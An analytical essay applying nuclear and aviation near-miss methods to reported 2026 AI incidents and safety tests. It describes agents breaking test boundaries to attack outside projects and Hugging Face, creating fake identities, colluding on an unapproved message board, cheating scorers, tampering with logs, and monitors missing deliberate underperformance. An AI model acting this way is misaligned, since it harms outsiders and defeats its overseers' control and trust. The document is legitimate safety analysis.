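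*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sorts the possible routes to war into 14 scenarios, which differ in such things as whether a state intends to strike first, whether a crisis or conventional war comes before the nuclear attack, and whether a false alarm plays a part. It also compiles 60 historical incidents that might have led to war, as a first step towards estimating a probability. This is close to building event trees before estimating the numbers on their branches. The list of incidents helps with the initiating events, but it does not show how close any incident came to war.

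Other authors have drawn up quite different lists. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, described 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, and argued that individuals had prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Bruce Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed 37 episodes and concluded that the world was rarely if ever on the brink, and that prudence deserved more credit than luck.

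Much of this disagreement is about which column of the ARMS matrix applies. An officer who prevents catastrophe by ignoring procedure has shown skill that nobody trained for or required. The remaining barriers were therefore "not effective", and the score is 2,500. If cautious officers and leaders are a dependable part of the system, the barriers were "effective" and the score is 50.

In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm false and reported it as such. Many accounts treat him as the last safeguard, but Pavel Podvig (2022) argued in *Did Stanislav Petrov Save the World in 1983? It's Complicated* that Soviet commanders would have waited for evidence beyond the satellite alarm before launching.

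Suppose, using invented numbers, that two analysts agree that an officer in Petrov's position had a one-in-two chance of passing the alarm on as genuine. One thinks that the high command would then have accepted it half the time and that the leadership would have launched in a fifth of those cases, which makes the chance of a launch 1 in 20. The other puts those two steps at 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, which makes it 1 in 2,000. Better evidence about Petrov would not settle this hundredfold difference, because it comes entirely from their estimates of later safeguards that his decision left untested.

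Routine false alarms provide a little evidence on those later steps. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported that over 18 months American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate a possible threat. Only four alarms went on to the next level of review. These figures give a usable initiating-event frequency over a stated period and a good deal of evidence about the first check. The higher levels were tested only four times and worked each time. A safeguard that fails one time in five would work four times in a row 41% of the time.

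### How people read a near-miss

Knowing how a decision turned out changes how people judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of decisions, including medical ones, and varied only the outcome. The students rated the thinking behind the same decision as better when the outcome was good. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the first experiment with 692 online participants and found the same bias, even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

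Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) studied how people judge near-misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Their participants included NASA staff and contractors as well as students. In one experiment, participants read about a manager who took questionable shortcuts on an unmanned space mission. One group read that the mission succeeded, another that it failed, and a third that a problem arose but the spacecraft still returned its data because it happened to be in the right position relative to the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure.

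In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. All knew the chance that the storm would wreck it. Those who had also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the earlier escapes made a given probability of failure feel less dangerous.

Whether this is an error depends on how firm the stated probability is. If the forecast is exact, the rover's good luck last week is irrelevant. If it is an estimate about as reliable as a record of four failures in ten storms, three more safe crossings should lower it from 40% to 31%, much as a stuck gauge could lower the estimate at the fuel depot. The experiments therefore show people overreacting to an escape, but a developer's engineers may be partly right to feel reassured when a monitor catches an agent.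 The manager experiment gives clearer evidence of error, because the sun's position has no bearing on the quality of his decisions.

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who learned of past storms that had by chance done no damage were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for the general public and for people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

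In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), the same team then compared near-misses that looked like disasters that did not occur with ones that looked like disasters that almost happened. The first kind led people to take more risk than people with no near-miss history, while the second kind cancelled this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying experience of the hazards.

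So two accurate descriptions can make the same event seem closer to catastrophe or further from it. "The monitor caught the agent within minutes" and "the agent was on another company's server when the monitor caught it" could both describe the invented case. Neither includes the probability that the monitor would have missed the agent.

These experiments mostly use hypothetical choices, and one research group ran most of them. The same group studied real behaviour in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), which analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other companies' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. The study is observational, so it can't show that perception alone caused the difference,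 but its results fit the experiments.

### Whether scoring safeguards separately helps

There are reasons to expect that structured scoring would reduce these errors. An assessor who has to write down the accident that could have followed has already described the event as a disaster that almost happened, and that description made people more careful. Asking about each remaining barrier also draws attention away from how the event ended. NASA's ban on citing past success directly targets the error found in the rover experiment.

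There is much less evidence that the procedures work. ICAO says that using experts to judge the remaining barriers makes the result far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, but gives no data to support this. NASA's three sessions were trials to refine the process, and did not compare its grades with those of engineers working without it. Researchers could test the procedures directly and cheaply by giving two groups of assessors the same event with different endings, having each group score the barriers, and checking whether the scores still depended on the ending.

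The two questions may not fully remove outcome bias, because the assessor knows which barrier held when answering the second. A go-around that worked looks like a stronger safeguard than one that came two seconds late. This could lead an assessor to answer "limited" for the Air Canada flight.

A written list of safeguards can also mislead by what it omits. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start came from each cause in a tree diagram. Among people shown a tree with several major causes removed, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen about sixfold, but it only about doubled. Car mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. People scoring an AI event from a list of barriers would probably give too little weight to a shared weakness that nobody had listed. The two aviation questions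 don't prompt them to look for one, whereas NASA's team did not screen out any fault that could disable several backups at once.

### Grading AI incidents by what could have happened

Rules on AI incidents mostly depend on harm that has already occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares them. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 contains a partial exception. It requires developers to report a frontier model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. This clause can apply even if nobody is hurt, but it requires a judgement about what "materially increased" means. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted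 system for collecting AI near-misses.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange events by how far the risk has materialised, from a hazard in the system, through its exposure to the outside world, to a near-miss and finally a harm event. This scale doesn't measure how much protection was left, so the Air Canada flight and a routine aborted landing could both count as near-misses.

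*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal, and it takes potential harm into account directly. It sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them as a flowchart that ends in "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Three kinds of event go straight to "escalate" whether or not anyone has been harmed: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. Other events escalate mainly when they cause severe harm that spreads across borders. A final criterion assigns an alert to near-misses that reveal a weakness shared by other systems or countries.

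They tried the criteria on ten incidents. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the potential harm if an attacker had exploited the flaw rated 4 to 5. The incident triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion, but would not have done so under a test based on actual harm.

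A potential severity of 5 gives only the row of the ARMS matrix. The criteria have no equivalent of the column, which covers the safeguards that remained, so the assessor decides informally whether an incident was "closely averted". As with the OECD's hazards, events with very different chances of ending badly can get the same label.

In the invented escape, the result depends on whether the assessor thinks the developer lost control of the agent. An assessor who thinks it did, even for a few minutes, sends the event straight to "escalate". One who thinks the monitor and the engineer kept the agent under control continues down the flowchart and probably ends at "alert". Which assessor is right depends on the strength of the remaining safeguards, which the flowchart takes as an input.

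An event can be excluded because its cause is uncertain, before anyone judges how close it came to catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues' test set included a case in which police in India stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, so the case failed the first step of the criteria.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the ten cases differently, and suggest group exercises to check. They varied the details of each incident to see when its classification would change. This tests the flowchart but does not measure how often two assessors would agree. They also point out that AI developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them, so the first person to judge how close an event came to catastrophe will usually work for a company that would prefer to say the system worked.

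## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Three AI near-misses from 2026 have enough published detail for an outsider to sort the safeguards by state, as with the generators at Catawba. A government testing body investigated the first itself, outside researchers investigated the second on the developer's premises, and journalists pieced together the third from unnamed sources. AI has no agreed end state like core damage, so each table below uses one that suits the case.

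### Nineteen actions in 122 test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, in which agents went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

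In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a publicly used open-source project, where a human maintainer decides whether to accept outsiders' changes. The agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. It also tried to get other people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, although some of the agent's actions had a limited effect outside the test.

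| Part of the sequence | What happened | State |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Malicious code reaches the project's users | Not reached |
| Initiating event | An agent under test acts against outsiders | 10 runs |
| Exposure | Seven models on two ranges | 122 runs |
| Developers' filters against hacking | AISI had switched them off | Absent |
| Limits on internet access | AISI had left access open | Absent |
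| Instruction to leave outsiders alone | AISI had not given one | Absent |
| Live monitoring of the test | AISI had none built for this | Absent |
| Some of the code-hosting site's network restrictions | An agent got round them | Failed |
| AISI's general security monitoring | Raised an alert on 28 July | Held, but late |
| Ending the runs | Staff stopped them all within an hour of the alert | Held |
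| The maintainer's review | Refused the code | Held |
| Sandbox protecting AISI's other systems | No agent tried to break out | Never called upon |
| Checks by the project's users | The code never reached them | Never called upon |

AISI deliberately removed the first two safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. As with generator 2B at Catawba, their absence doesn't show how well they would have worked. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

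Unusual data transfers alerted AISI's security team, but only after the fact. By then the malicious code had already reached the maintainer, so this end state depended heavily on the maintainer's judgement and hardly at all on the monitoring. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

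One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about maintainers in general. Another disclosure from the same week shows what can happen when nobody is in a position to refuse or nobody checks. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that a malicious package from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, placed in a public library of Python software, had run on 15 systems.

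### What 10 in 122 measures

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval would be 4.0% to 14.6% if each run had the same chance of producing unsanctioned actions, independently of the others, but neither condition holds.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5. AISI gives the number of runs for both models, so a separate rate can be calculated for each.

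| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall 8% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. With Mythos 5 alone the rate would have been 21%, and without it about 1%.

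The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If, to use an invented figure, only four of the ten runs that went wrong did so without help from an earlier run, trouble would start by itself in about 3% of runs, with an interval of 1% to 8%. The runs may be even less independent than this example assumes, so the intervals in the table are too narrow.

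Part of the rate may reflect a mistake by the testers. In a number of runs they set up the prompt wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. An analyst would want separate event trees for these two groups, and AISI's summary does not give the number of runs, out of ten, in each.

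None of this shows how often AI systems behave this way in ordinary use. AISI asked the models to hack something and tested them with open internet access and without the developers' filters, a configuration that is not commercially available. It cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. It is also unsure to what extent the agents thought the outside world was part of a fictional exercise, and the evidence so far is mixed. An agent that would do this only when it thinks it is in a game poses a different risk from one that would do it anywhere.

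The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but there are far more runs. If a deployed model behaved this way a thousandth as often as Mythos 5 did in the test, and people started a million runs a day, there would still be about 200 such events a day.

Even for AISI's own testing, 122 may be the wrong denominator. AISI examined these runs closely because an alert went off during one of them, which makes them a biased sample, like a year chosen because the fuel depot's gauge stuck. If AISI had also run nine clean evaluations of the same size, under the same conditions and with the same models, the rate would be 10 in 1,220, or 0.8%. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, which should show whether the July runs were unusual.

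### The attack on Hugging Face

Two weeks before AISI's alert, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cyber test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

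These numbers come from an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Six days is short for an event with 70,000 messages, but the investigators could read the agents' transcripts, which outsiders usually can't do.

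Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring software worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

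| Part of the sequence | What happened | State |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Agents keep running where OpenAI cannot stop them | Not reached |
| Initiating event | Agents under test organise to cheat and attack an outside company | One campaign, about 700 agents |
| Exposure | One test | Tens of thousands of agents |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 shared a message board | Failed |
| Separation between the test and the outside world | Agents reached Hugging Face | Failed |
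| Hugging Face's defences against intrusion | Agents broke in | Failed |
| OpenAI's detection of an attack in progress | OpenAI made the connection a week after it ended | Failed or absent |
| Hugging Face's detection | The company disclosed the attack on 16 July | Held, but late |
| Records of what the agents did | Agents tried to tamper with logs, but investigators could reconstruct events | Held |
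| OpenAI's ability to shut the agents down | OpenAI moved to contain them on 20 July | Never called upon during the attack |
| Protection of the model's weights | Copying them would not have helped the agents with the scorer | Probably never called upon |

Shutting down the agents worked within an hour for AISI and might have worked just as well for OpenAI. But OpenAI could not use a shutdown to stop an attack it had not noticed, so the July attack provides no evidence about how well shutdown works against 700 agents acting together.

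The dates rule out the possibility that the attack stopped on 13 July because OpenAI recognised its agents' work and intervened. Hugging Face may instead have shut the agents out, the test may have reached its scheduled end, or the agents may have got what they were after. In the first case, a safeguard worked. In the second, a time limit presumably set for another purpose ended the attack. In the third, nothing stopped the agents, and the outcome was mild only because they wanted something fairly harmless. That third case would rate as "not effective" under the aviation scheme.

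The 700 agents that joined the attack also can't be counted as 700 independent events, because they recruited each other. They made up between 0.8% and 3.5% of all the agents, if the total lay between 20,000 and 90,000, but that share isn't a rate at which individual agents attack. The number that joined depended on how well the group organised itself through the message board, and without the board there might have been a few scattered attempts at cheating and no attack.

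Treating the 700 as separate events would greatly inflate the estimated frequency of attacks. Suppose an analyst had expected one such attack in every 20 tests of this size, with the confidence that comes from having watched ten tests, which is a Gamma(0.5, 10) prior. Counting one attack in one more test raises the estimate from 0.05 to 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.14 attacks per test. Counting 700 raises it to 700.5 ÷ 11, or about 64 per test. The sensible count is one, so this huge body of transcripts adds a single observation to the estimate of initiating-event frequency.

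Analysts learn more about safeguards from it, because it exposes a common-cause failure. Testers who run many agents in separate compartments rely on each agent's discoveries staying with that agent. If a discovery spreads, a weakness that one agent in a thousand would find becomes available to all thousand. Agents in the AISI test also used what other agents had left behind, although the models, the test and the testers were different. Separation between agents therefore failed in both July cases, and calculations that treat simultaneous runs as independent will understate the chance that many safeguards fail on the same day.

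In the Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gave a personal view of the attack as a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That description does not establish how close the attack came to catastrophe, but the possibility that it was the last warning affects how to interpret a later lack of near-misses. The danger may have passed, but later agents may also be better at avoiding notice, or the danger may have grown, as in the earlier example of clumsy and capable models.

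### A false report about a Chinese ship

The third case involved an intelligence report rather than a test or an agent acting by itself. According to the report, which circulated across the US military in spring 2026 during the US war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

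Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* sets out the steps as CNN's sources described them. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. Aircraft were reportedly in the air when officials checked the underlying information and found that the identification was wrong. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), they discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, which the military then called off.

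| Part of the sequence | What happened | State |
|---|---|---|
| End state | US and Chinese forces exchange fire | Not reached |
| Initiating event | A chatbot misidentifies a ship's cargo | One known case |
| Exposure | Intelligence reports written with AI | Unknown |
| The analyst's check of the chatbot's answer | The analyst passed the claim on | Failed |
| Common standard for verifying AI output | Officials say there is none | Absent |
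| Review before the report went out | The report circulated with the error in it | Failed or absent |
| Officials' check before the boarding | Found the error | Held |
| Restraint by the boarding party, the ship's crew and both governments | No boarding took place | Never called upon |

All of this comes from people CNN did not name. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) cites four sources, two of whom said armed personnel were preparing to board. The Pentagon and the command concerned did not comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" rests on one source.

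News accounts of the incident also differ slightly. In Outlook India, the source who said that the report "almost started a war" is the same person who called it entirely false. In TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, they are two people, which would make the evidence slightly stronger. TechRadar's headline includes the phrase "nuclear arms on board", although the sources spoke of components. The Straits Times reported that the analyst misidentified the material, while Outlook India reported that the chatbot did. Who made the mistake matters when counting initiating events. If chatbots make such errors every day and analysts usually catch them, the rare event was the analyst's lapse, and better checking might help more than better chatbots.

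The safeguards in this case were probably not independent. The analyst had used AI to write up the claim, so it reached officials looking like any other intelligence report. Readers who trusted the format had less reason to look at the evidence, so the analyst's lapse weakened the next safeguard. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. Either problem would weaken the checks on many reports at once.

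The check that worked is the hardest to assess, because the published accounts leave open why the officials looked. If the military always examines the source material before boarding a foreign ship, the check was a dependable safeguard. If somebody happened to become curious, it might be missing next time. The two readings would put the event at opposite ends of the aviation matrix, as with Petrov and the Soviet high command, and the public does not know enough about the military's procedures to decide between them.

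### Incidents without denominators

AISI published both the number of events and the exposure for its July runs. Only a rough number of agents is public for the Hugging Face attack, and nothing usable is public for the Chinese ship.

For the ship incident, TechRadar gives the closest figure to a measure of exposure, meaning the number of chances for such an error. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. However, CNN could not establish whether the analyst's chatbot was a government system or a commercial one, so the figure may describe a different product. Most prompts on such a service also could not affect a military operation. The relevant number is how many intelligence reports analysts produced with AI in the same period, which could plausibly be 500 or 50,000. One error would then mean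 a rate of 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, and those rates would justify very different responses.

Collections of incidents have the same gap, because they count failures without the hours of operation in which they occurred. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by the large AI companies went against what users wanted, escaped a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The list shows that such behaviour is not confined to one company or one test. But 44 incidents would be alarming in a thousand hours of operation and a very good record for a new technology in a billion.

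Comparing developers' incident counts without accounting for exposure, meaning how much their agents are used, can make the safer developer look more dangerous. Suppose that one developer reports 20 incidents over 10 million hours of agent use and another reports two over 100,000 hours. The first had 2 incidents per million hours and the second had 20, so the developer that reported more incidents would be ten times safer per hour. It might also be more honest, since a company that looks harder for incidents will find more. Trends also need to account for exposure. If people use AI agents ten times as much next year and the number of incidents rises tenfold, the agents have not become more dangerous per hour.

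Reactor analysts settled on the reactor-year because one year at full power is much like another. AI has no such natural unit, since one run may last minutes and another several days. An agent with open internet access also has chances to do harm that an agent confined to a spreadsheet lacks, so their combined hours mean little. The 1969–79 reactor estimates had a mild version of this problem because they averaged over plants of different designs. A usable record for AI agents would have to break exposure down at least by model, by what the agent could reach and by which safeguards were on. AISI's summary comes closest. It gives the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved and describes their access, but it omits the hours and the number of runs with a faulty prompt.

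Estimating how often a safeguard fails also requires knowing how many times it was needed. One maintainer refused one agent's code, but nobody has published how many malicious submissions by AI agents maintainers have seen, or how many they accepted. A network restriction that blocks an agent a thousand times produces no incident report, while its one failure makes the news. An analyst who used only published incidents would conclude that network restrictions almost always fail.

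METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to commission deep investigations of the worst ones, led or reviewed by independent researchers. It also wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access could help establish why an agent made its attempt, which analysts need to know to sort initiating events by cause. Better tracking would still provide only the number of incidents. Calculating a rate also requires the amount of usage, which companies already have in their logs. Publishing it would take little effort, and the main drawback for companies would be the comparisons others would then draw.

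### Events that nobody noticed

The published count also leaves out undetected events. In the AISI case, an alert about one run led staff to review all 122, and they found unsanctioned actions in nine others. Without that alert, AISI might have recorded no incidents that week.

According to AISI, general monitoring flagged one of the ten runs, which gives a rough idea of how much it missed. The estimate is weak, with an interval from 0.3% to 45%, and other alerts might have followed if staff had not stopped the runs. If the true rate were 10% per run, an evaluation with ten such runs would have about a 65% chance of setting off at least one alert (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% for an evaluation with only one. General monitoring would therefore tend to find clusters and miss isolated cases, so the known events would look fewer and more dramatic than the events that happened.

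Other evidence from the summer suggests that long delays are common. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations in wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed more cases on the same day in August as AISI, and that some of the attempts the two described on third-party systems had succeeded. In the Hugging Face case, the victim made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had chosen a target that was worse at noticing intruders, OpenAI might have found out much later or not at all.

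Missing events distort the two factors by different amounts. Suppose that agents challenge a safeguard 100 times and get past it 20 times. Every blocked attempt leaves a log entry, but people notice only half of the successful ones, because a successful intruder usually leaves less trace. The record then shows 90 attempts and 10 failures. The count of attempts is only 10% too low, but the safeguard appears to fail 11% of the time instead of 20%. Counting only published incidents has the opposite effect of making the failure rate look too high, and an outsider can't tell which error is larger for a given company.

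Scheduled tests of reactor pumps have the advantage that a broken pump can't conceal its failure. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer. They do not seem to have been trying to hide from investigators, who could still reconstruct what they did. But an analyst counting AI near-misses from logs has to allow for the possibility that the logs of the most serious events are also the most likely to have been altered.

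The closest equivalent to a scheduled test is to review stored transcripts, as AISI is doing. Such a review provides the number of runs checked as well as any new incidents, so it is informative even if it finds none. If AISI checked 1,000 past runs under similar conditions and found no unsanctioned actions, it could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate for such runs is below about 0.3%. That assumes the review would catch every case. If the automated scan and the experts together would catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. AISI can measure the share they catch only by testing them on transcripts where the answer is already known.

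## What controlled tests add

Controlled tests can supply the figures missing for the 2026 incidents, because testers choose how many runs to make and record all of them. They can also measure the two factors separately, though under conditions that differ from ordinary use. To learn how often a model starts an unsafe sequence, testers switch off safeguards that would stop it and count the runs in which it tries. To learn how often a safeguard fails, they instruct a model to do something harmful, so that every run tests the safeguard, and count the runs it misses.

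### How often a model starts

In September 2026 AISI published a simulation based on behaviour like that in its July runs. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent has a hard hacking challenge, a list of networks it may attack and, in most cases, notes on many failed attempts. Internet access appears to be on by accident, but nothing was actually connected. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, made up the response to each of the agent's commands.

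AISI ran each scenario five times and counted the runs in which the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project outside the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, tried this in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer of the scenarios, never did.

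Astra's figure comes from about 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 25% to 33%. If the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, AISI would have only 100 independent results, and the interval would be 20% to 38%.

AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block hacking, and thinks they would probably have stopped much of this behaviour. The simulation did not test sandboxes or monitoring, and it had no one to answer the agent's questions. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as a yes. A supervisor could have refused those requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a supervisor who waited for a request would not have stopped them.

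The 29.2% also understates how often Astra started, because many runs stalled earlier, when the agent failed to get past the simulated checks on new accounts. Those checks are a safeguard, so the figure combines an initiating event with a safeguard failure.

AISI also tested a safeguard that was absent in July, an instruction to leave outsiders alone. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten worst scenarios, Astra's full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The instruction thus failed in about one in six of the runs that would otherwise have gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a fall from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 in an earlier version of the test, or about one failure in 30. Both results suggest that the sentence would have helped a great deal in July, but most of July's unsanctioned actions came from Mythos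 5, which may respond to it differently.

### Tests that disagree about the same models

Other tests rank the two OpenAI models the other way round.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an outside software project during a hard hacking challenge (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked a planted target in the test system during a hard hacking challenge (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
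| Drew a serious flag on a simulated coding task (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |

The tests in the top two rows both gave an agent a problem it could rarely solve and a forbidden way around it. In the OpenAI test, the shortcut was inside the test system, while in the AISI scenarios it led to other people's software. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during Astra's training, and that training may have carried over to one situation better than the other. OpenAI also wrote its test after the Hugging Face attack, using the type of problem its agents had been attempting when it happened. A test built around an older model's known failure tends to make a newer model look good.

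The test in the coding row is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It raised 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

The measured rate of misbehaviour depends as much on how it is defined as on the choice of task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a separate AISI study of rule-breaking in hacking tests. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of those runs, although it never attempted a full supply-chain attack in the September simulation. The five models' rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, a much narrower spread than in the table. An analyst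 estimating the frequency of an initiating event has to use a test that counted that event.

### How often a safeguard fails

OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, gives failure rates for several safeguards. The prompt-injection rows cover malicious instructions, hidden in material the model reads, that it is supposed to ignore.

| Safeguard and demand | Failure rate with GPT-6 Astra |
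|---|---|
| Model resists prompt injection, per query | 0.21% |
| Model resists prompt injection, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
| Monitor with full view catches an attack on the planted target | 0% |
| Monitor that sees only the model's reasoning catches hidden underperformance on a knowledge test | over 89% |
| First layer of OpenAI's working monitor catches hidden underperformance on coding tasks | 97.9% |

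In the monitoring rows, OpenAI had told Astra to attack or underperform, and in the last two it had also told Astra to avoid detection.

Monitors therefore missed nothing in some tests and nearly everything in others, depending on what they had to catch. A deliberately poor answer is harder to catch than an attack on a server because it looks like an honest mistake, whereas the attack leaves conspicuous actions behind. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. An analyst scoring an event needs the monitor's failure rate for the kind of demand that the event involved, since no single rate covers them all.

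The prompt-injection rows differ partly because they measure different things. The 8.5% figure, from the security company Gray Swan, is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed about 45% of the time. If instead the attacks always work in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the figure stays at 8.5% however often the attacker tries. The published figure fits both cases, so estimating the risk from a more persistent attacker would require more data.

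Gray Swan's attacks also date from the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, and attackers who can study Astra may do better. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. It chose prompts that had worked on earlier models, so those models naturally score worse.

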